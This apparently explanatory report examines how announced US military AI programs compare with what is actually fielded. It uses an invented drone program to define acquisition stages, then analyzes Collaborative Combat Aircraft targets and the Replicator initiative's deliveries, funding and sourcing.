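# Gaps between announced and fielded military AI programs

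## What it means for a military AI program to be fielded

A defense ministry can truthfully call an AI program on track, under contract, delivered and successful while few combat units can use it. Those descriptions refer to different events, sometimes years apart, and officials often don't specify which one they mean.

Military AI includes software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, aircraft that navigate without a pilot, planning tools for headquarters, and networks that pass data from sensors to weapons. Armed forces tend to announce such programs with a quantity, a date and a promised effect. For three American programs, there is a fairly full public record of what happened after the announcement. Under Replicator, the Pentagon promised in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is a plan to link the sensors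 and weapons of all the services. Project Maven began in 2017 and grew into targeting software. Comparing any of these programs with its announcement requires fixed terms for the steps between announcement and fielding.

### From announcement to effect

An *announced goal* is what officials publicly said a program would deliver, to whom and by when. Suppose an army announces Heron, an invented program for 3,000 small scout drones that recognize armored vehicles by themselves. The drones are to go to 120 infantry companies, 25 to each, within 24 months. When the 24 months are up, the program might look like this:

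| Stage | Evidence that proves it | Heron at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A speech or document with a number and a date | 3,000 drones |
| Funded | Money that the legislature has appropriated | Enough for 2,000 |
| Contracted | Signed orders with quantities and delivery dates | 1,600 |
| Delivered | Acceptance papers signed by a government representative | 1,100 |
| Fielded | Units with trained crews, spare parts and permission to fly | 400 |
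| Connected to other systems | Target data reaching other units' systems in a live exercise | 250 |
| Used in operations | Mission logs | 60 |
| Shown to be effective | Results with and without the drones, in realistic conditions | None yet |

All eight entries describe the same program on the same day. An official who wants good news can report that 1,100 of the 1,600 drones on order have been delivered, or 69 percent. A critic can report that 400 of the 3,000 announced have been fielded, or 13 percent. Both figures are accurate. If the contract called for 1,000 deliveries by this date, the program's managers can also say that Heron is ahead of schedule, because they measure progress against the contract, not the speech the public remembers. The "none yet" at the bottom means that nobody has made the comparison, so the drones may still be excellent.

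The Pentagon plans its spending in the Future Years Defense Program, which projects funding over five years, so the fiscal 2026 edition runs to 2030 (Congressional Research Service [CRS], 2025). Congress still has to appropriate the money, mostly a year at a time. A *program of record* has its own approved line in that five-year plan. An experiment or pilot has no such line and relies on whatever money can be found for it. This may be enough to buy drones once, but it is much less suitable for later expenses such as replacing their batteries in year four.

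A count of military AI programs can change a great deal depending on which stage is counted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects. According to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the Army had about 232 of them, 23 of which had become procurement programs. The Navy had 215, with about 39 funded through procurement, and other defense organizations had about 125, with eight. Across those three groups, 70 of 572 projects, or about one in eight, had reached procurement, which is still some way from having a unit trained to use the system.

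*Delivered* means that the maker has handed over a system and the government has accepted it, whether or not a unit can use it yet. *Fielded* means that a unit has the system and the training, support and authority to use it in operations. Not all officials and analysts use the terms this way. *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 Belfer Center study by Richard Haley, Michael Harteveldt and Ethan Kessler, discusses the changes that the services must make to bring "fielded systems" to full operational capability, using "fielded" to mean nearly the same as "delivered".

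The later stages can happen in a different order from the one in the table. Soldiers can use a prototype in combat before it has a budget line, and a drone can help the platoon flying it even if it doesn't share data with anyone else.

Effect is the hardest stage to establish, partly because buyers tend to measure other things. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article on how militaries adopt AI, argues that American procurement favors measures such as accuracy and reliability over operational ones. The article draws on open-source trackers' records of roughly 2,800 strikes through mid-2024 by the Lancet, a Russian munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and loiters over an area before diving on a target. Strike records are much closer to effect than accuracy scores are. But such trackers depend heavily on footage that someone chose to publish, so they probably miss many failures,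 and a strike count does not separate the software's contribution from the operator's.

### What a unit needs besides the equipment

Pentagon planners group the requirements of a working capability under the acronym DOTMLPF-P: doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy. Materiel is the only one of these that can be shipped, and the Army War College counts spares and consumable supplies under it as well as weapons. While the Pentagon was reporting that its Replicator quantities were on track, the Belfer Center study found that new technology requires extensive changes across the whole list.

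The company's 25 Heron drones will stay in a container until there are rules, training and support for using them. Someone has to write down when a platoon should launch a drone and when it should ask for a helicopter, and decide which soldier carries the drone and what that soldier stops carrying. Crews need practice, including practice at noticing when the software is wrong. The battalion needs a repair bench, spare rotors, a safe place to charge lithium batteries and airspace to fly in. Commanders and their lawyers have to decide whether a match by the recognition software is enough to justify firing on a vehicle.

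GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's most expensive programs since 1990 have wasted billions while often failing to field a usable capability. It gives the Army's augmented-reality headgear for close combat as an example.

Two official milestones come close to fielding in the sense used here. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, gives the standard definitions. A system generally reaches *initial operational capability* when some of the units scheduled to receive it have it and can employ and maintain it. It reaches *full operational capability* when all of them have it and can do so. Each system's requirements document sets the specifics, and "some" can be few. If Heron's document sets the initial threshold at 12 companies, the program has passed it, with 400 drones in 16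 companies, while 104 companies still have nothing they can use. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. If that is right, the 104 companies are the more important figure.

### Why AI is harder to observe than ships or missiles

Anyone with satellite photographs can count frigates, and arms-control inspectors have relied on such physical evidence for decades. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but permitted another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, which gave inspectors a physical property to check. The paper argues that AI has no comparable measurement, and that research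 into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to supply one that experts would generally accept.

With software it is not even obvious what to count. American law on major weapons assumes that something countable exists. In the statute on Selected Acquisition Reports, which are cost reports to Congress on the largest programs, the U.S. Code defines a program's unit cost as, in effect:

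unit cost = (development + procurement + system-specific construction) ÷ number of finished items

That works for drones, but a target-recognition model could be counted as one item (the model), 40 (the headquarters that run it), or 20,000 (the people with accounts). Each choice gives a different price per item and impression of how much the force has.

Performance is a separate difficulty because the same software may work in one place and fail in another. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticize the use of technology readiness levels for AI. These levels are the Pentagon's scale of maturity, from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in its operational environment). A model might reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. An image-recognition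 model that does well in clear weather may do badly in fog, and one trained mostly on desert images may struggle in jungle.

A system that was ready at deployment can stop being ready even though its hardware looks the same, because retraining changes the model and performance can drift as conditions change. A test result therefore applies to one version of the software under one set of conditions. Browne and Bailey want assessors to examine five more things before deployment: alignment with commanders' intent, confidence grounded in testing, governance, data, and the preparation of the human users. They argue from known and little disputed weaknesses of machine learning, but have not tried the scheme on a fielded system.

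Good test data is also scarce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit of AI for weapon systems, gives the example of submarine detection, for which developers must collect and label many images of various submarines. Rival navies do not share such images. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that only about 2 percent of AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) relate to defense, and most of those cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. GAO has also listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the challenges that the Defense Department and other agencies had identified in buying AI.

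The label "AI-enabled" also has no fixed meaning beyond the Pentagon's 2018 definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which could describe a route planner as well as a targeting system. A second GAO audit, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) but concerned with strategy and inventories, recommended common terminology and found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. The department issued a lexicon in September 2023, but defining terms does not establish how much of a given system's work the AI does. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a history of misleading claims that conceal the part humans play.

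These are all difficulties for outsiders. The software's owner can log every query, error and user, but outsiders may not have access to those logs.

### Who produces the evidence

In the United States, the team that manages a purchase, called the *program office*, has the most complete records. These include the contracts, delivery receipts, schedules and much of the test data, and they also measure the office's own performance.

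GAO's auditors can examine internal documents and interview officials, and they publish what the Pentagon does not consider too sensitive. They are strongest on cost and schedule. In its July 2026 weapons assessment, for example, GAO put the average time for a major program to deliver a capability at over 12 years. However, audits take months and seldom show what a particular battalion can do on a given day. CRS analysts work mostly from public documents, so they are more useful on budgets and program history than on anything the Pentagon has not released. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can investigate a single program or complaint in depth, but they choose their subjects case by case and often publish reports with passages blacked out.

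The closest evidence of effectiveness comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons. The law requires it to summarize its work each year, most recently in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization in May 2025, the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Authorized civilian positions in the audit's staffing table total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. GAO credits the changes with streamlining some processes, but staff told the auditors that they now had more programs to cover, some in unfamiliar fields.

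The testers' coverage is thinnest for the fastest-moving programs. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route that skips some of the usual steps. Quick routes matter for drones and AI because a program that promises results in two years can hardly take a route that averages twelve. In February 2026 the testers' list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published that August. The lawmakers behind the letter, who openly oppose the cuts, also report that by July 31 all of the testers' unclassified annual reports were gone from the testing office's website, which anyone could check at the time.

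Journalists sometimes obtain information that officials did not mean to release, usually in fragments. In March 2025, Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) revealed the contents of a memo closing the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared military strength. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) adds that Hegseth asked for a plan to rebuild it in another form. An encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, says the office has been restored with a smaller budget, but a July 2026 Department of Defense list of officials (2026) still shows the director's post as disestablished.

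*Net assessment* is a comparison of two sides' real military strength, including how each would perform against the other. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, defined it to include doctrine, training, logistics and effectiveness in various environments as well as weapons (reproduced in *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*). Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* recounts a lesson he took from the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, that the side with more tanks lost because Israel was better prepared to recover and repair its own and held the ground where they had broken down. Bowers and Hiim (2026) similarly argue that analysts should judge the rivalry between the United States and China by each side's concepts for fighting a future war instead of by ships or budgets. A net assessment of Heron would start from the 400 drones that crews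 can fly and estimate how many would still be finding vehicles after a week of enemy jamming.

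## Turning an announcement into a claim that can be checked

To compare what units have with what officials promised, someone first has to rewrite the announcement as a sentence that could turn out to be false. The sentence needs six parts: what system, how many, what it must do, for which user, by what date and under what conditions. If officials never stated a part, its entry should be "not stated" rather than a sensible guess, because a guess looks like part of the promise once a few people have repeated it.

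The Heron announcement does fairly well by this standard. The army named a system (small scout drones), a number (3,000), a task (recognizing armored vehicles), a user (120 infantry companies) and a date (24 months), but it left out the conditions in which the drones must work. If they find tanks on a clear day at a test range but not in rain or under jamming, people could disagree about whether the army has kept its promise.

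Real announcements are usually less complete. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is the US Air Force's program for jet-powered drones that fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. The first version, Increment 1, includes two models, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A (prototypes carry an extra Y, as in YFQ-42A). In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a conference, "We intend to have at least 500 of these in service by 2032." According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), Meink added that they would perform many of the missions now flown by crewed fighters. He gave a system, a number, a date and a rather loose task, but did not specify a user or conditions.

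### Choosing which promise to check

Most programs have more than one announced goal, because officials revise them. Congress, allies and rivals reacted to the original wording, and only a record of original targets can show how far to trust the next target. The latest revision reflects what managers have learned since, and it would be unfair to fault them for dropping a goal that stopped making sense. But if a program is judged only against the latest version, officials can keep it from ever counting as late by postponing each deadline before it passes.

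Judging a program by the latest version of an announcement can also be too harsh. If the Air Force had 300 CCAs in service at the end of 2032, that would be 60 percent of Meink's goal but about three times the first order that officials described in 2024. Keeping every version with its date, and naming the one used for each score, would fix this.

The record should also include the milestones before delivery, because GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found major programs that delayed them while keeping their delivery dates unchanged. The counting rule can change too. The Air Force used to count only the fighters assigned to a unit's wartime mission. In October 2025, according to CRS's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), it proposed adding backup aircraft and the reserves that replace losses, because the old method left out about 15 percent of the aircraft in combat units.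 For a force with 1,000 aircraft in those units, the count would rise from about 850 to 1,000 without any purchases. The new rule may well be better, but a number under the old rule can't be compared with a goal under the new one.

An announcement can also be read strictly or generously. "By 2032" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "In service" could mean fielded, or only that the Air Force owns the aircraft. The second ambiguity is especially hard to resolve for CCAs. Officials have suggested that crews could do much of their training virtually while the airframes fly less, and CRS's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) raises the problem of storing hundreds of them. The Air Force may intend to keep a jet in a hangar for months, so low flying hours would not show that a unit can't use it.

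A strict reading of an announcement guards against officials who word a goal loosely and later claim success, but it can also hold them to something they never meant. A generous reading avoids that unfairness, and a program that fails even that reading has plainly failed. It helps to check the program against both. If it passes only the generous reading, the verdict has to state which reading it uses.

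Announcements also mix equipment goals with reform goals. When the Air Force awarded CCA production contracts in June 2026, it promised both aircraft and a new way of buying them. The plan in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* is to buy the software separately from the airframe, keep several vendors competing, and pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs. Either goal can succeed without the other. The Air Force could end up with 500 excellent jets that all depend on one software supplier, or with only 60 jets but several competing software vendors. Someone who cares mainly about procurement might reasonably prefer the second outcome. But the reform goal needs its own sentence and its own evidence, or it can be used to excuse late aircraft. Good evidence of reform would be one vendor's software flying on both aircraft models, or a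 change of vendor with a record of how long it took.

A planning figure is different from a commitment. Planners need some number before they can estimate how many hangars, ranges and mechanics they will need. For example, the Air Force has a goal of 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035, but its report described this as a "desired" inventory, not a set of "procurement targets". Such figures could arguably be treated as promises anyway, since companies and rival air forces may act on them whatever the label. The counterargument is that officials who get blamed for every working assumption will stop publishing them.

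### The 1,000 aircraft of 2023

The best-known CCA number began as a planning figure. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, gave planners an assumption of two drones for each of 200 future fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s:

(2 × 200) + (2 × 300) = 1,000

Kendall said in the same speech that the number was not "an inventory objective", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force planning for 1,000 robotic wingmen*. It was for analyzing matters such as unit organization, training ranges and maintenance.

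Much of the coverage was firmer than that. Defense One (2023) wrote that the service was "planning to buy 1,000 CCAs" and then immediately quoted Kendall's denial. Militarnyi's *The US plans to receive more than a thousand combat aircraft* and Aviacionline both added a deadline of 2030, although Kendall's quoted words contain no date. The Air Force also used firm wording in its own account of the speech, *Kendall outlines clear path for modernizing Air, Space Forces*, which states that CCAs "will number about 1,000".

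The Air Force never promised 1,000 drones by 2030, so it can't be behind on that promise. The figure was more than an exercise, though, because it became a goal three years after the speech that people usually cite for it. In 2023, officials described it to Breaking Defense as a "nominal quantity" for a first tranche. In April 2024, Kendall told Congress that the service might eventually buy 1,000 to 2,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. By June 2026, the Air Force was saying outright that it intended to field about 1,000, again with no date.

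### The record of revised targets

The nearer-term targets were much smaller. Kendall testified in April 2024 that the Air Force expected to have "over 100 on order or delivered" in Increment 1. An earlier edition of the CRS report describes these as orders over the next five years. Two years after Kendall's testimony, the service gave Congress a figure of more than 150, according to Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031*.

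| Date | Aircraft | What the figure counts | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1,000 | Planning assumption | None | DefenseScoop |
| April 2024 | Over 100 | On order or delivered | About 2029 | Air & Space Forces Magazine; CRS |
| April 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Possible long-term purchases | None | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| November 2025 | No number | An operational capability | End of the decade | CRS |
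| March 2026 | 100, under review | Production | 2029 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| April 2026 | Over 150 | Acquired | Before fiscal 2031 | Army Recognition |
| June 2026 | Over 150 | Procured, "combat capable" | End of the decade | U.S. Air Force |
| June 2026 | About 1,000 | Fielded | None | U.S. Air Force |
| September 2026 | At least 500 | In service | 2032 | DefenseScoop |

The third column changes almost as much as the second. An aircraft on order in 2029 might not reach a squadron until 2031, so going from 100 "on order or delivered" to 500 "in service" is a bigger step than the fivefold increase in the numbers.

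The June and September goals are also hard to reconcile. If the Air Force had only a little over 150 aircraft when fiscal 2031 began, in October 2030, it would need nearly 350 more within 15 months if "by 2032" means the start of that year, or within 27 months if it means the end. Even the later deadline would require about 155 a year. Anduril has said that its line can already deliver up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*, and General Atomics also has a line. If Anduril is right, factory space may not be the main limit. But CRS notes that aircraft deliveries typically lag purchases by several years, so most of the orders would have to come well before 2032. Meink's plan probably implies a 2030 figure well above 150.

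### What the Air Force has bought

A budget request is only a proposal, and it can be misleading about how much money a program has. The Air Force put total CCA funding for 2026 at $804.4 million, but it requested only $111.4 million in regular research money, after receiving $711.7 million the year before. The request alone would suggest a steep cut, but Congress had already provided $678 million through reconciliation, a special procedure for one-time spending laws.

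The 2027 request could mislead in the opposite direction. Military Times (2026) reported that it included $996.5 million to begin production and about $1.37 billion for research and development. The budget documents available at the time did not give the number of aircraft, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Air Force once projected a price of about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35. At that price, the production money would buy about 33 aircraft. Officials say the real price is lower, so the number could be higher. In early September, shortly before Meink's speech, Congress had not settled on a final 2027 defense authorization act, and that act would not itself supply the money.

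Production contracts, completed aircraft and deliveries are firmer signs of progress than the request. The Air Force signed production contracts with both makers in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, but did not announce how many aircraft it had ordered. Anduril's Ohio factory completed its first YFQ-44A in late July (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). In September the Air Force received a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*).

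The aircraft's main military user so far is the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron that works out how to use them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) describes a July exercise in which the squadron's airmen practiced operating from a dispersed base. This is useful preparation for fielding, but the squadron is not a combat unit.

### What has flown, and what the software has done

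The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril announced the YFQ-44A's first flight that October. A YFQ-42A later crashed in the California desert shortly after takeoff. General Atomics resumed flights about a month afterwards with safety and software upgrades, according to a news digest from AIAA, an aerospace engineering society.

By September 2026 both models had flown alongside crewed fighters, which is easy to mistake for working with them as a team. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, described real teaming trials as still to come, and Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, made the same distinction for the Anduril jet.

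Two tests a year apart show how a demonstration can be mistaken for a capability. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled a drone from the cockpit over Nevada in a flight the companies paid for (Breaking Defense, 2025). The drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics aircraft standing in for a CCA, so recording "F-22s can control CCAs" after that test would have been premature. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot first controlled an actual FQ-44 in October 2026. The pilot gave it high-level directives instead of steering it, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). The flight supports the program's central idea, but one success doesn't establish how often the link works or whether it works under jamming.

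In a July 2026 test, a YFQ-44A released an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, General Dale White, who oversees the program, called such tests "operational validation" that the aircraft can carry out a firing sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot. A human still decides whether to fire. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert and the target existed only as data. The test therefore supports the claim that the aircraft can release a weapon on command, but provides little evidence that it can hit an aircraft that is trying to escape.

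When Meink set the goal of 500, the Air Force had not chosen a main supplier for Increment 1's *mission autonomy* software, which works out how to carry out a pilot's instructions. Defense Daily reported that software from RTX Collins and Shield AI had begun semi-autonomous test flights, using a government-owned standard that should let different vendors' software run on different aircraft. In June the Air Force admitted six vendors to a pool and paid three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, to compete through the first of two six-month phases. It plans to pick the main supplier by summer 2027. That date is an early check on the whole schedule, because a long delay would leave less time to test the chosen software and train units with it.

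### The claim in checkable form

Meink's statement could be tested in two quite different ways. The entries in the last two columns are interpretations, and the Air Force has not committed to either set.

| Part | What Meink stated | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Increment 1 models only | Any version |
| Number | At least 500 | Excludes backups and reserves | Includes them |
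| Task | Many crewed-fighter missions; which ones not stated | Air combat and ground attack | Any one such mission |
| User | Not stated | Combat squadrons | Any Air Force unit |
| Date | By 2032 | December 31, 2031 | December 31, 2032 |
| Conditions | Not stated | Realistic tests with jamming | Ordinary exercises |

The strict claim is:

> On December 31, 2031, US Air Force combat squadrons will have at least 500 FQ-42As and FQ-44As, not counting backups and reserves, with the trained people, support and authority to use them. By then, the aircraft will also have performed air combat and ground attack missions in realistic tests with jamming.

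And the generous one:

> On December 31, 2032, the US Air Force will own at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft of any version, including backups and reserves, and the type will have performed at least one crewed-fighter mission in an exercise.

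## Counting what was delivered: the Replicator drones

On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, told an industry conference that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in an effort she called Replicator. The systems would operate in several domains, such as the air and the sea, and would be *attritable*, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing them. When the two years were up, the Pentagon would not say how many systems it had delivered.

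"Multiple" means more than one, so the announcement called for at least 2,000 systems by August 28, 2025, at the latest. The goal did not tie the number to a particular task, unit or set of conditions. Replicator succeeded on a generous reading if makers had delivered 2,000 systems of any kind by that date, but a strict reading requires that the services had fielded all 2,000 by then.

### Where the number came from

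In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in June 2026, Hicks and a former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, trace the program to a suggestion in June 2023 from an adviser, Joy Shanaberger. The Pentagon had already identified more than 40 barriers to adopting new technology. Shanaberger thought its leaders would change more by delivering one thing quickly than by ordering another round of process reforms. Hicks chose drones because every service had been slow to adopt them, and because Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, was asking for them.

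The number in Replicator's goal, "multiple thousands in multiple domains", came from a rough feasibility check. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who advised on future forces, and his team reviewed what the department was already funding or had asked Congress to fund. They judged that enough of it could mature within two years. The planners put the first year's cost at about $500 million.

The total was more than a guess, but nobody could have calculated it from a list of models and quantities, because the Pentagon had not yet chosen the systems. Staff began estimating the candidates' factory output and unit prices only that autumn. Hicks and Sherman say the announcement came first because they had watched officials water down or delay other leaders' ideas, and a public number with a date would make this one hard to back out of. The announcement was also partly a message to China.

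### What the Pentagon chose

Hicks approved the first batch, or tranche, of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the speech. The steps from confirming what commanders need to choosing a system that meets it normally take one or two years. Replicator's staff ran these steps at the same time, often by getting everyone who had to agree onto one secure call. The Pentagon announced the first tranche in May 2024 and confirmed the first deliveries a few weeks later. It announced the second tranche that November.

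Officials have disclosed only some of the systems. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) names these:

- **Switchblade 600**, from AeroVironment, a munition that loiters until its operator finds a target.
- **Altius-600**, from Anduril, which the Marine Corps received as a loitering munition.
- **Ghost-X**, from Anduril, and **C-100**, from Performance Drone Works, both small scout drones that went to the Army.
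- **Dive-LD**, an Anduril undersea vehicle that press reports, but not officials, have linked to the program.

The Pentagon has also confirmed that it chose uncrewed boats. The first tranche relied heavily on Army systems, which is surprising for a program aimed at the Pacific. *First round of Replicator to heavily feature Army systems, Bush says* (Albon, 2024) reports that the Army's acquisition chief called the Army the "biggest player". CRS lists range among its open questions, because small drones designed for a land battle may not fly far enough to be useful over an ocean.

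The systems also differed widely in maturity. Aditi Kumar helped run Replicator as deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. At an August 2025 panel, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), she said that some systems, such as the Switchblade, already existed and needed only faster production. Others were bets on new designs and new companies, and might not reach "hundreds or thousands" in time. The second tranche included an Air Force drone that was still in development, according to Defense Daily's *DoD's Replicator 1.2 Includes Small UASs, Loitering Munition, Drone Development Effort*. Funding such a drone could be worthwhile and still add nothing to the number delivered by August 2025.

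Albon (2024) reports in *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* that by August 2024 the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts. A contract might cover a thousand drones or none, so these figures are a poor guide to how many systems were coming.

Seven of the companies were hired to write software for autonomy and for *command and control*, meaning the ability of a commander to direct many drones from different makers as a group. Kumar admitted to thinking mainly about hardware at first, and said that software turned out to be the real challenge. The team spent about six months just gathering test data scattered across Pentagon offices. Kumar also said that the difficulty rose sharply at around 30 systems operating together, and that the department was "not there yet". A force could therefore own 2,000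 drones long before it could send out 100 as a coordinated group.

### How much money there was

In March 2024 Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years, split roughly evenly between them. CRS gives three smaller figures: $300 million that the Pentagon asked to shift from other accounts in fiscal 2023, $200 million that Congress appropriated for 2024, and $500 million that the Pentagon requested for 2025. Although these add up to $1 billion, they are not a reliable breakdown of Hicks's total, because two of them are requests and some of the $300 million probably became the $200 million.

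Congress must approve any movement of money between accounts, or *reprogramming*, above a certain amount. Hicks and Sherman recount that Senate appropriators canceled the funds in the accounts that the Pentagon had offered up and put the money into the 2024 defense budget, rather than wait for four committees to debate the request. The published figure of "more than $200,000,000" was set below the real one to avoid revealing what the Pentagon was buying.

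The 2025 request ran into a bigger problem because Congress passed no regular defense budget that year. It relied instead on a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that holds spending at last year's levels and generally bars new programs. In July 2025 a reconciliation law provided $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman interpret as replacing the missing money.

| Amount | What it was | Add it to the total? |
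|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Request to shift fiscal 2023 funds | No, because some of it probably reappears in the next row |
| Over $200 million | Fiscal 2024 appropriation | Yes, as a minimum |
| $500 million | Fiscal 2025 request | No, because Congress passed no regular budget |
| $500 million | July 2025 reconciliation law | Yes, but it came very late |

That makes at least $700 million. The total may well be close to $1 billion, since Senator Roger Wicker, chair of the Armed Services Committee, wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had already spent $500 million.

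When the money arrived matters more than the total. The reconciliation law took effect on July 4, 2025, 55 days before the deadline, which left hardly enough time to sign contracts, let alone build drones. So the program probably had between $200 million and $500 million in dedicated money that arrived early enough to produce deliveries on time. It also had some support that the table leaves out. Hicks made the services and other sponsors pay for most of the second tranche's hardware, and the continuing resolution may have kept some of the 2024 funding lines going.

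### The source of "hundreds"

The usual account is that Replicator promised thousands of drones and fielded hundreds. The most authoritative source is CRS, which wrote in January 2026 that "one former defense official" had noted that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025. CRS linked the sentence to the Brookings panel, and the official was T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had directed the drone effort at DIU.

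Allen told Brookings that the team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" by the time he left. He said it had ordered thousands more, which factories were still producing. He called this a win and "sort of mission accomplished". Hicks and Sherman date his departure to June 2025.

CRS changed this account in small ways that all made it sound worse. It presented a June figure as a summer figure, replaced "delivered" with "fielded", and left out the thousands on contract. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of Pentagon spending, then cited CRS for the claim that only hundreds had materialized by the August target date. It didn't mention that CRS was relying on one person who had left before that date. Each source in this chain could defend its wording, but the claim still comes from one person, even when it appears in several places.

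Allen's figure of "hundreds" is still credible. He ran the program and was defending it when he gave the figure, so he had reason to give a larger one if it was true. There is also some independent support from "several current and former defense officials," who suggested a count in the hundreds around the deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*. The Pentagon declined to confirm or correct that count.

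Replicator almost certainly missed its August 28 deadline for delivering 2,000 systems, even if Allen's "hundreds" meant 999, the most it could mean. Deliveries began in May 2024, so 999 systems over 13 months would be about 77 a month. To meet the deadline, makers would have had to deliver another 1,001 in about two and a half months, or about 400 a month. Production can speed up, but no official has claimed that it increased fivefold.

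The public evidence on fielding is thinner, though what exists is rather encouraging. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had taken over a unit with no modern drones. A year later the brigade had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and the commander had found in exercises that they were some of its most lethal weapons. The staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing, which shows that the unit had been using the drones. However, this account covers only one brigade and comes secondhand from someone who helped equip it.

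### Official claims and a classified evaluation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's Senate testimony in June 2025 does not contradict Allen, though it may sound as if it does. Hegseth testified that Replicator had "made enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems", with thousands more planned. That description could fit a program that had delivered 600. Hicks had used similarly safe wording that January, when she said the program was "on track to meet our stated goal". Neither official said how many systems had been delivered.

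In late September 2025 the Wall Street Journal published a much more critical account, based partly on unnamed sources. It reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in the planned quantities. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different companies. The drone news site DroneXL (2025) summarized the article as describing repeated failures in testing. The Journal's sources disagreed about the cause, and some blamed the military for pushing systems that weren't ready, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon's Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags*.

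The program's leaders had already conceded part of this. A month before the Journal's article, Kumar said the testers were "blowing up some boats" and that testing was supposed to look like that. Allen said the team "probably didn't select the perfect systems". The disagreement is mostly about whether the failures were a normal part of trying new technology or a sign of poor choices. To decide, outsiders would need to know how often each system failed and whether its maker fixed it.

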